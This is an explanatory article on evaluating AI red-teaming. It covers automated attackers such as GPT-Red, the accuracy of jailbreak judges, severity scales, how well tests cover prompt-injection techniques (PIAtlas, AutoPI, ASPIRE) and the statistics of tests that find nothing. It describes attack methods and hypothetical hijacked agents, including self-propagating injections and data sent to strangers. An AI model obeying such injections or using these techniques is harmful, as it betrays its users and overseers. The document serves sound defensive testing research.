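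Some of the change is real, though. The 2025 search relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model not specially trained to attack. By 2026, an ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without testing it did about as well as the human average. It did better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. An automated attacker is now better than the typical contestant at finding words that achieve a given goal from a given place. Nobody has yet shown that it outperforms the best specialists, or a few hundred people working on the same target.

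Wallace and colleagues say their result does not mean that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it does not. Its operators still set its goals. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that after OpenAI added self-copying to those goals, attackers similar to GPT-Red found injections that make an agent pass them on to other agents, so far only in training environments.

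GPT-Red has also had less practice with attacks that unfold over several messages or are hidden in images. Human testers will keep covering those gaps, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house to prevent misuse, so companies that use OpenAI's models cannot test their own products with it. Independent testers must rely on people and weaker automated attackers, and they cannot repeat the tests that produced the 84% and 0.05% figures.

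## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every attack success rate, including the 84% and 0.05% that OpenAI reports for GPT-Red, depends on which attacks a scorer marked as successful. All scorers make mistakes, and when real successes are rare, even a fairly good scorer can be wrong about most of the attacks it marks as successful.

### What each kind of scorer checks

The simplest scorers search the reply for particular words. Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, recalls that Microsoft's PyRIT began this way, looking for a password in the output or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. String matching takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same reply. It works well if the attacker's goal is a string, such as a password planted by the testers, but it does not account for what a reply means. A testing tool used by Noumi and colleagues once reported many successful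 jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to make one judgement, such as whether a reply is harmful. It processes the whole reply, but may do badly on replies unlike its training examples.

Testers can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, with written instructions (a rubric) on what counts as success. Song's team found that such judges flagged off-topic replies and harmless ones that sounded dangerous, but missed harmful content wrapped in disclaimers and polite phrases.

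In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared a classifier and three language model judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Of the replies the judges flagged, 81% to 94% were harmful, but the judges caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. Gao's figures imply that the classifier would have reported an attack success rate of 53% and the weakest judge 3%, compared with about 45% according to the human labels. The judges were small open models and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a better judge might come much closer to the human figure.

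For an agent, a program can check what the agent did from the log of tool calls or the final state of the system. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, the documentation for an agent toolkit, treats revealing protected data in a reply as a different violation from sending it out through a tool. Dreadnode's *Scorers Reference* includes a scorer for agents that get around restrictions on their tools. Such programs rarely misread the log or the system's state, but they check only what the tester thought of. A program that checks only the recruiter's shortlist will miss an agent that emails the candidates' addresses to a stranger. The program may also count as a success something that would have happened without the attack, so the tester should submit the same CV without the hidden line for comparison.

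People can judge cases that no rubric covers, and researchers use their labels to check the other scorers. But people are slow and expensive, they disagree about borderline replies, and few can tell whether a plausible answer on a specialist subject is correct.

Microsoft's team spent months collecting several hundred prompts and replies, with human grades, to measure PyRIT's scorers. A new model, rubric or temperature can change a scorer's accuracy, so PyRIT keeps separate accuracy figures for each combination. It prints any figures it has for the scorer in use beside the scan results.

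### How many reported successes are real

Two numbers describe a scorer's accuracy. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Readers of a test report mostly want the precision, which is the share of reported successes that are real. Precision depends on sensitivity, the false-positive rate and how often the attacks really work.

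Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the sensitivity and φ the false-positive rate. As a share of all attempts, the scorer reports πη real successes and (1 − π)φ false ones, so

precision = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Noumi and colleagues give pattern-matching scorers a detection rate of roughly η = 0.9 and a false-positive rate of roughly φ = 0.3. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The false-positive rate is high because modern models' harmless replies often contain the phrases these scorers look for. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and 20 of them (2%) succeed. The scorer catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 294 of the 980 failures. The tool therefore reports a success rate of 31%, but only 18 of the 312 attempts it flagged, about 6%, succeeded.

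If half of all attempts succeeded, 75% of the successes reported by the same scorer would be real. Precision measured on one set of replies therefore cannot be applied to another. Gao's classifier had a precision of 84% on a set in which nearly half the replies were harmful. With the same error rates and 2% real successes, its precision would be about 11%. Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the scorer's precision, measured on a human-labelled sample of the same data.

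False positives distort the rate per scenario even more, because one is enough for a scenario to count as broken. With a false-positive rate of 30% and independent errors, a tester who makes ten attempts at one goal has a 97% chance of recording at least one success against a target that resists every attempt.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found this problem with an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate of any method, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's false positives. They advise testers to collect several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

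### Adding a second scorer

A tester can also pass every reported success to a second scorer and keep only those that both scorers accept. The table continues the example of 1,000 attempts, with a second scorer of the same quality as the first.

| Attempts | Real successes | Failed attacks | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Accepted by the first scorer | 18 | 294 | 6% |
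| Accepted by both, independent mistakes | 16 | 88 | 16% |
| Accepted by both, identical mistakes | 18 | 294 | 6% |

Each independent scorer multiplies the odds that a report is real by η/φ, which is 3 here. The odds rise from 1:49 to 3:49 and then to 9:49, a probability of about 16%. The second scorer removes about 200 false reports, but also about two real ones. A better second scorer, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, would raise the probability to about 34%.

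A second scorer adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If refusals that quote the request fool both scorers, the second counts the same 294 failed attacks as successes. Noumi and colleagues warn that giving one model two differently worded rubrics amounts to using a single scorer. They recommend a judge from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake.

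Schwinn and colleagues came close to testing this arrangement. They ran five attacks on four open models, used one judge to pick out the replies that looked harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of those replies. They then tried four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this set. On average, these judges did little better than chance, so using one of them as the second scorer would have added almost nothing.

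The judges also shared many mistakes. One judged 59% of the replies correctly overall, but only 30% of those that the other three had all got wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong, so a majority vote would not fix these mistakes. However, the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so these results don't mean that judges are this poor on ordinary replies.

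### Attempts without a verdict

Scoring can also make a target look safer than it is. PyRIT, for example, counted an attack as failed when its scorer could not judge the reply. Noumi and colleagues expect real successes to go unjudged more often than failures, partly because a judge may return no verdict on an answer that complies only in part. If 40% of real successes get no verdict, a scorer that detects 90% of the successes it judges detects only 54% of all successes, and those it misses may include the most serious.

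PyRIT's refusal scorer automatically counts a reply blocked by a content filter as a refusal, according to Microsoft's documentation. Treating the attack as failed is correct if the filter is part of the product under test, because the attacker got nothing. If the filter belongs only to the tester's set-up, the model may have been complying, so the blocked reply is no evidence that the product is safe.

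Some tools now treat results without a verdict separately from successes and failures. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, written for its testing framework Inspect, excludes them when calculating accuracy, so one correct answer, one incorrect answer and two without a verdict give an accuracy of 50%. DefectDojo, a program for tracking vulnerabilities, imports an undetermined PyRIT result as a low-severity finding for a person to read.

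Leaving out attempts without a verdict is better than counting them as failures, but it assumes that they succeeded at the same rate as the rest. Testers can avoid this assumption by reporting a range. If 100 attempts produce 10 successes, 70 failures and 20 without a verdict, the success rate is between 10% and 30%, assuming every verdict is correct.

### Whether the answer would work

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers marked a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the answer has to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use.

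The SEAV method splits a reply into steps and checks each one against web sources. It then works out which steps depend on others and whether they are in the right order. Finally, a language model scores how usable the whole answer is, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.25 counts as a successful attack.

The first test of SEAV used 154 replies from models that had deliberately given a wrong answer instead of refusing. Five other scoring methods counted 57% to 96% of these replies as successful jailbreaks, and SEAV counted 42%. That is better but still high, although nobody had independently confirmed that every reply was wrong.

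Another experiment used 137 ordinary how-to guides. When the team rearranged the steps so that a procedure could not work, SEAV reversed 61% of its approvals, while StrongREJECT, one of the five other methods, reversed 1.5%. SEAV also reversed about 10% of its approvals when the new order still worked.

The team then used SEAV to re-examine step-by-step replies that four public collections had recorded as successful jailbreaks:

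| Collection | Earlier successes re-examined | Share SEAV reclassified as invalid |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0% |

SEAV rejected 58 of the 245 replies, or 24%. Each rejection is a disagreement between SEAV and the original label, and no independent reviewer decided which was right. On 262 human-labelled replies from JailbreakQR, SEAV and StrongREJECT were each about 92% accurate, so SEAV is not simply the better scorer. SEAV also accepted some instructions too vague to follow.

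If SEAV is mostly right, earlier studies overstated how much useful help attackers got, but the safeguards in those studies still failed. Wu and colleagues accept that a model should refuse some requests, such as those for weapons of mass destruction, however poor its answer would be. A test report can give both how often the model complied and how often its answer was usable. Chouldechova and colleagues' objection to comparing unlike success rates applies to these two rates as well. Checking 1,000 replies for usability costs about $200 and takes about nine hours if SEAV handles them one at a time, so testers may want to check only the reported successes.

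### How serious a finding is

Once testers have confirmed a finding, the system's owner needs to know how urgently to fix it. DefectDojo rates severity by whether the safeguards held, not by how alarming the attacker's goal sounds, because the tester wrote the goal. This makes ratings consistent, but it gives a forbidden essay the same rating as working malware.

For ordinary software, the best-known severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The assessor rates how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, and whether it needs an account or a user's help. The assessor also rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a formula combines these ratings into a score out of 10.

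Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three similar systems to 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. The scores varied little. For example, the eight attacks that extract data from a model differed on only one CVSS factor, complexity, and all scored either 6.8 or 8.6. SSVC, another of the systems, put all eight in its most urgent class.

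One reason is that most of these attacks arrive over a network and need no special privileges, so several CVSS factors hardly vary. Another is that a jailbreak may do no technical damage to the system, and CVSS has no factor for what somebody does with the answer. One weakness in this evidence is that the researchers averaged and reviewed scores produced by three language models, and averaging itself reduces variation.

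Ordinary severity scales are more useful when an attack on a model has the same kinds of consequences as an attack on other software. In October 2026, GitLab fixed a flaw that let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly run commands in other users' names. The flaw's entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an SSVC rating of "total" for technical impact and lists no known exploitation.

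In March 2026, OWASP published version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System for agents. It adjusts a CVSS score for ten characteristics of agents that can amplify the harm, and for any mitigations. Alhajjar and colleagues also want clear criteria for adding AI weaknesses to the existing catalogues for software.

Scales for rating the severity of jailbreaks developed after a dispute in 2026. Researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke Anthropic's Fable 5 model and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS (2026), an American policy research centre, the US government then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public entirely. Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially "narrow", and its severity remained disputed.

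When the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with five levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the first score is zero, the finding is informational, whatever the others are. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower.

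A rating on this scale needs a date, because it can change even if the model does not. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have rated as severe, because the example assumes that no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

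Anthropic also has an interest in how serious jailbreaks of its own models appear. The rule against lowering a level limits Anthropic's discretion only after somebody has judged the four scores. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. Its criteria resemble three of Anthropic's four.

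The homework tutor's finished essay would be informational on Anthropic's scale because it doesn't help anyone attack a computer, but it is the failure the school wanted to know about. Owners with similar concerns have to define their own severity levels, preferably before they see the results.

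## Measuring how much has been tested

An attack success rate describes only the attacks that testers tried. If the recruiter's system resists 1,000 hidden lines in CVs, its owner still needs to know whether those were 1,000 different attacks or one attack in 1,000 wordings. Testers measure this with a coverage figure, the share of a list that the test reached. The list may contain lines of code, neurons, kinds of harm, ways into the system, sequences of tool calls or attack techniques. A test can cover most of one list and little of another, so readers can interpret a figure such as 90% only if the tester names the list.

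### Lines of code and neurons

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that ran during the tests, means little for the model itself. It is still useful for the ordinary code around the model, such as the check that decides whether an agent may send an email. Coverage can show that the testers never ran that check, but not whether the check gave the right answer when they did.

Methods for measuring the coverage of ordinary programs do not carry over to neural networks in any straightforward way, as *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains. *DeepXplore* (2017) had already proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. With a threshold *t* and a set of tests *T*, the formula is

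neuron coverage = (number of neurons with output above *t* for some input *x* in *T*) / (total number of neurons)

In a small example network, one picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons, so the coverage is 62.5%. The method raises coverage by picking an inactive neuron and using the gradient to alter the picture until that neuron activates.

A simple threshold is easy to satisfy. If each neuron independently responds to half of all inputs, ten inputs are enough to activate 99.9% of the neurons. Researchers therefore devised stricter versions, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. One divides the range of values each neuron produced during training into *k* sections and counts the sections the tests reach. Another counts the neurons whose values go outside that range during the tests.

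Neuron coverage lost favour mainly because it has limited correlation with robustness, as *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports. *DeepXplore* also acknowledges that a neuron does not always correspond to a particular task, so a tester cannot use a list of inactive neurons to identify which attacks are missing.

Researchers have since found more modest uses for neuron coverage. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that jailbreaks and normal requests produce clearly different neuron coverage, and proposes using the difference to detect jailbreaks and to decide which tests to run first. Both uses require only that unusual inputs produce unusual activity inside the model, so they can work even though 95% neuron coverage doesn't mean that testers have dealt with 95% of the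 danger.

### Kinds of harm and ways in

A tester can instead list the harms that matter to the owner, such as data theft or misuse of tools, and count how many the test reached. When Wei and colleagues did this with six categories, stock attack templates found 18 vulnerabilities, compared with 47 for the team's own search. But both methods found at least one failure in every category, so both had full coverage. Full coverage therefore does not show how thoroughly a tester searched within each category.

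The measure is better at exposing a narrow search. When Wei and colleagues dropped the requirement to cover the six categories, their search still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two categories. The total alone would hardly have shown the change.

Ways into a system are easier to list, because the developer knows which mailboxes, documents and web pages the agent reads. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that begins by making such a list. The system examines an agent's tools and data sources, proposes prompt injections that might cause harm, runs them, and records how far each one got. Across seven simulated settings, including banking and software development, at least one attack succeeded through each of the 27 places where the system could plant text. The successful attacks also used 60 of the 61 tools that fetch such text.

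At the harmful end of the chain, only 52 of the 90 tools that change something, for example by sending a payment, did what the attacker wanted. On AgentDyn, the harder of the two benchmarks, the figure was 27 of 63. He and colleagues attribute the gap to tools that an agent can use only after several earlier steps. The other tools may be safe, or ASPIRE may never have reached them. Reporting "all entry points covered" doesn't show which is the case, or how many different attacks went through each entry point.

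### Sequences of tool calls

An agent can do harm even when nobody attacks it, by calling reasonable tools in a bad order or with the wrong inputs. Nobody can test every sequence, because ten tools already allow 100,000 sequences of five calls. Testers therefore usually count only the patterns that a realistic task would produce. Even a complete set of these patterns leaves out the inputs to each tool. For example, an agent that looks up an account and then pays an invoice makes the same two calls whether or not it pays the right account.

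In *Who Tests the Testers?* (March 2026), Chen, Yan and colleagues audited three public sets of safety tests for agents and found a way to measure coverage without counting every possible case. For each test case, a language model wrote a rule that would have prevented the agent's mistake. The team then reduced these rules to a compact set that still prevented every unsafe action in the benchmark. A model also listed realistic workflows for the same tools, worked out where each could go wrong, and turned them into 500 new test cases for each environment. The team added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and removed each new case that became safe. They counted the cases that were still unsafe after the last rule as uncovered.

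Chen and colleagues report that, across 12 environments, the benchmarks did not cover more than 20% of unsafe behaviours. In one new case, an agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from a different, forwarded email. The share not covered ranged from 5.6% of the new cases in one combination of environment and model to 78% in another.

The agent's ability accounts for some of this variation. In another test on five environments, the uncovered rate was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, apparently because GPT-5 was better at applying the rules to situations they did not mention. The judge that labelled actions as safe or unsafe was about 92% accurate in an earlier evaluation, and errors at that rate could account for much of GPT-5's uncovered rate.

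The uncovered rate rose as the team generated more cases, then levelled off. This could mean that few kinds of failure remained, or that the model writing the cases could not generate new kinds. Chen and colleagues do not claim absolute completeness. They excluded malicious users, so the audit does not measure how well the benchmarks cover deliberate attacks. It does show that an agent can have a rule for every failure in a benchmark and still fail on ordinary tasks with the same tools.

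### The weakest class of attack

For deliberate attacks, a list of techniques is more relevant, since an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present such a list for prompt injection, a taxonomy called PIAtlas. It sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, not by the attacker's goal or the channel that carries the text. Its six classes come from a simplified account of the decisions a model makes before it acts on an instruction. Damianakis and Psounis compared these classes with the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier classification schemes and found none that required a seventh class. They still call the six a heuristic, because a new kind of attack could show that the account is incomplete.

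Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, use the taxonomy to state the central argument for measuring coverage. Let *R<sub>c</sub>* be the share of scenarios in which a target survives the best possible attacker who uses only class *c*. Let *C* be the set of all classes and *S* the classes that a test includes. Then

min<sub>*c* in *S*</sub> *R<sub>c</sub>* ≥ min<sub>*c* in *C*</sub> *R<sub>c</sub>*

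The left side is what the test measures, and the right side is the target's survival rate against the attack class it resists least. Omitting classes can't lower the minimum survival rate, so a test that omits some overstates robustness unless it includes that class. Suppose a target survives in 95% of scenarios against one class, 90% against another and 40% against a third. A test without the third class gives a result of 90%, but an attacker who uses the third class breaks the target in 60% of scenarios.

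Even the right side is optimistic, because real attackers can switch between classes. If one class breaks three of ten scenarios and another breaks two others, the survival rates are 70% and 80%. An attacker who tries both classes breaks five, so the survival rate falls to 50%.

The inequality also assumes the best possible attacker within each class, which actual attackers are not. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, Gemini withstood the attacks in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not make the most of it. A test can therefore include a class of attacks and still be inadequate if its attacks in that class are poor.

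Many benchmarks omit some classes of attack. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the stored attacks in public collections and counted a class as present if at least 5% of a collection's attack templates used it. The agent benchmarks that researchers usually use to evaluate defences contained between two (InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench) and four (AgentDojo and AgentDyn) of the six classes. The number of attacks was a poor guide to their variety. The 2,000 templates from Agent Security Bench covered two classes, while 20 templates from a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues covered all six.

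People attacking a live defence made different choices from the people who wrote the benchmarks. In a contest to hijack a simulated email assistant, one class appeared in 69% of the sampled attacks, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates. This comes from a single contest, and other defences might push attackers towards other classes. But a defence that resists all of AgentDojo's stored attacks has no result at all for two of the six classes. (Searches that write new attacks for AgentDojo's scenarios, like the ones Nasr and colleagues ran, do not have this limit.)

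### AutoPI

In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published AutoPI, an automated attacker built to cover the taxonomy. This version of the taxonomy divides the six classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a fixed attack. A language model then writes one injection for every sub-technique and rewrites each failure up to three times, using its own diagnosis of the failure. AutoPI stops at the first success or after at most 529 attempts.

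Damianakis and Psounis compared it with three recent attackers on AgentDojo, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner collects successful strategies in a library before the attack, Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning against a series of harder targets, and AutoDojo has a language model improve its injections during the attack. Three separate runs of a language model then labelled the techniques in each successful injection, with the attacker's identity hidden, and a technique counted if two of the three runs agreed.

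| Attacker | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 5 | 10% |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 43% |
| AutoPI, refining the fixed attack only | 20 | 68% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 65% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 87% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 62%, without the hardest group of tasks |

AutoPI got 91% of the techniques to work, and no rival got more than 65%, but Climbing the Hill broke twice as many scenarios. AutoPI's results are more useful to a developer deciding which weaknesses to repair, and Climbing the Hill's to a buyer estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed.

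The gap between 31 and 22 probably exaggerates AutoPI's advantage. AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list of techniques that is used to measure its coverage, and its inventors wrote that list. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4. They also measured how much the injections differed as texts, without using the list. On that measure PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI, depending on which software compared the texts. AutoPI led clearly once they excluded the scenarios that the fixed attack had already broken.

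AutoPI's other advantage is that it uses less GPU time. Counting any training, one attempt takes about 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.9 for AutoDojo, at least 4.7 for Climbing the Hill and 14.5 for PIMiner. Broad coverage takes many attempts, so it is easier to achieve when each one uses less GPU time.

### Attackers that repeat what works

The attackers with high success rates in this comparison relied on a few techniques. One technique appeared in more than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes, and another in 95%. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. Training that rewards only success encourages this, because an attacker that has found a reliable technique gets no extra reward for finding others. GPT-Red also came to rely on a few techniques when OpenAI trained it against a single defender. Refinement without training can have a similar effect.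 When AutoPI only refined AgentDojo's fixed attack, 99% of its successes kept at least one technique from that attack.

Training a model against a narrow range of attacks can also leave it vulnerable to other kinds. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to resist machine-written attacks that clustered around two templates. After the training, the success rate of a kind of attack it had not included rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The increase is small and comes from one experiment, but a test that used the same two templates would not have detected it.

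ASPIRE provides the clearest comparison between success and variety. It normally combines a search for new weaknesses with a search that develops promising ones, but He et al. also ran each search alone. They counted a vulnerability as unique if it was a new combination of harm, injection method and place of entry.

| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
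| Develop promising attacks only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Look for new weaknesses only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both together | 52.4% | 96 |

Of the two separate searches, the one with the higher success rate found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. This search developed promising attacks, and its count was low partly because the set-up limited it to ideas from ASPIRE's initial survey of the agent. The totals also depend on how finely the researchers distinguish one harm from another, and they cannot be expressed as shares of all vulnerabilities because nobody knows how many exist.

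Success rates can mislead in the same way about defences. Of the three defences that He and colleagues tested, PIGuard lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo the most, from 52% to 42%, while MELON lowered it only to 51%. But across both benchmarks, MELON removed 18 of the 96 unique vulnerabilities and PIGuard removed 12. All six of ASPIRE's injection methods still worked in at least one case against each defence.

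Nor does a count of unique vulnerabilities show whether they are spread evenly. Suppose a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the findings falls into each of *K* categories. He and colleagues calculate

evenness = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>* / ln *K*

which is 1 when every category has the same share and 0 when one category has everything. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacking model, the evenness across kinds of harm was 0.90. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it was 0.59, although the smaller model had the higher success rate on AgentDyn. An owner who saw only that success rate might think the smaller model had done the more thorough job.

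### Techniques tried and techniques that worked

AutoPI counts a technique as covered only if it succeeds, so a perfectly robust target would score zero. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model in the study, the full sweep covered 9 of the 34 techniques and broke 6 of 97 scenarios. The labelling rule was stricter for this model, requiring all three labels to agree, but coverage dropped mostly because so few attacks worked.

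This way of counting makes sense for comparing attackers on the same target, or for collecting varied attacks to train on, but not for judging how thorough a test was. Suppose one team tries all 34 techniques and nine work, while another team tries only nine on a different target and all nine work. Both have a coverage of 9 out of 34, but the first target resisted 25 techniques, and nobody knows how the second would respond to the 25 that weren't tried. A report needs both the number of techniques tried and the number that worked.

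A tester cannot reliably count the techniques tried from the test plan, because an attack may not use the technique planned for it. Among the sweep's labelled successes against Qwen3.6-35B, only 78% showed the technique that AutoPI had specified. On a different benchmark, the model that wrote the injections returned nothing usable for 24% of the sweep attempts, because it refused some of the goals. For an accurate count, the tester has to label the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, and leave out any that never reached the target.

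A search that stops at its first success also gives later techniques fewer chances. In AutoPI's full sweep, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques never appeared in a successful injection, some perhaps only because they came late in the order. ASPIRE's records avoid this confusion by marking each combination as confirmed, partly successful, failed or untested. He et al. do not treat a failed attempt as proof of security.

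Even a complete list covers techniques only one at a time, but the typical stored attack in public benchmarks combines three. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three, and AutoPI's experiments did not systematically test any of these combinations. The list will also grow as people invent attacks, so if a test covers the whole list this year, the same test may not cover it next year.

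A tester therefore cannot defend the claim that a system is "95% tested". The strongest defensible statement names the target, the list and the number of attempts, and separates what worked from what failed and what nobody tried. For the recruiter's system, it might read:

> "Between November 9 and 20, 2026, we attacked version 2.3 of the system with all its filters on. We attacked through CVs and cover letters but not through linked web pages. We tried 31 of the 34 techniques in the November 2026 PIAtlas list, one at a time, making ten attempts with each technique in each of 20 scenarios. Four techniques worked at least once, and each of the other 27 failed in all 200 attempts."

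## What a test that finds nothing shows

In the sample statement for the recruiter's system, 27 techniques each failed in all 200 attempts. Some of them may still work, because a technique that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average would fail 200 times in a row about two-thirds of the time. How much the owner can conclude depends on the number of attempts and on how closely they resemble a real attacker's.

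### Upper limits from zero successes

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%. The limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher value of *p* would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. The limit is about 1.5% after 200 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

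At a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test therefore never rules out that an attacker with the same number of attempts as the tester will very probably succeed. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

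The true rate is probably lower than the upper limit. Laplace's estimate of the rate is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.1% after 1,000 failures. It assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test. On that assumption, an attacker with another 1,000 attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success. An owner with good reason to expect a robust or a weak system would get a different estimate from the same test.

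The same arithmetic applies to a measured attack success rate, such as the 0.05% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after about 1,400 attempts and a 95% chance after about 6,000. A tester would also need about 6,000 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.05%.

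A test that finds no failures is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean run of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, should change an estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose an owner thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After a clean run, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%. For failure rates below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts would change the odds between a rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. Kaur concludes that no affordable benchmark can provide the evidence developers need about failures this rare, so they need other kinds of evidence.

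### Findings seen only once

A test without a successful attack still produces many observations of the system's behaviour, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses such observations to estimate what a fuzzer has missed. The method comes from ecology. A biologist who has caught 1,000 insects in a rainforest may want to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. In fuzzing, each test input corresponds to an insect, and each kind of behaviour, such as one path through the program's code, corresponds to a species.

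The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the number of insects caught. If the biologist took each insect out of the collection in turn and checked whether the other 999 included its species, the species would be missing only if it had been caught once. If four species were caught once, four of the 1,000 insects would have been new to the rest of the collection, so the chance that the next insect is a new species is about 0.4%.

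For the recruiter's system, a tester could submit 1,000 CVs with hidden lines and sort the responses into kinds. The system might ignore the line, quote it, warn the recruiter about it or raise the candidate's score slightly. Suppose no candidate gets an interview and four kinds of response each appear once. The next CV then has about a 0.4% chance of producing a new kind of response. A successful attack would be a new kind, so its estimated chance is at most 0.4%. If the tester had recorded only success or failure, all 1,000 responses would be of one kind and the estimate would be zero. That would be far too optimistic, so the tester would do better to use the 3/*n* limit.

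Böhme checked such estimates by fuzzing six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results. But they predict what the same fuzzer will find next. A person, or a fuzzer that searches differently, may soon find things that the first fuzzer would take years to reach.

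An ordinary 95% limit is unreliable if testers stop when the figures look good. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a limit that stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing. They apply it to the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, reasoning that a developer can repair or plan for the failures already seen.

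The method tests whether the chance of a new failure is still at least 0.3% by imagining a gambler who bets on each session at odds that would be fair if the chance were exactly 0.3%. A session with nothing new increases the gambler's money by up to 0.3%, while a new failure can lose almost all of it. If the chance is 0.3% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. Once the gambler has $20, the developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.3%. A gambler who bets everything from the start reaches $20 after about 1,000 sessions with nothing new, in line with the 3/*n* rule. Li and colleagues spread the money over smaller bets and later starting points so that one early failure does not ruin the gambler, but this takes more sessions.

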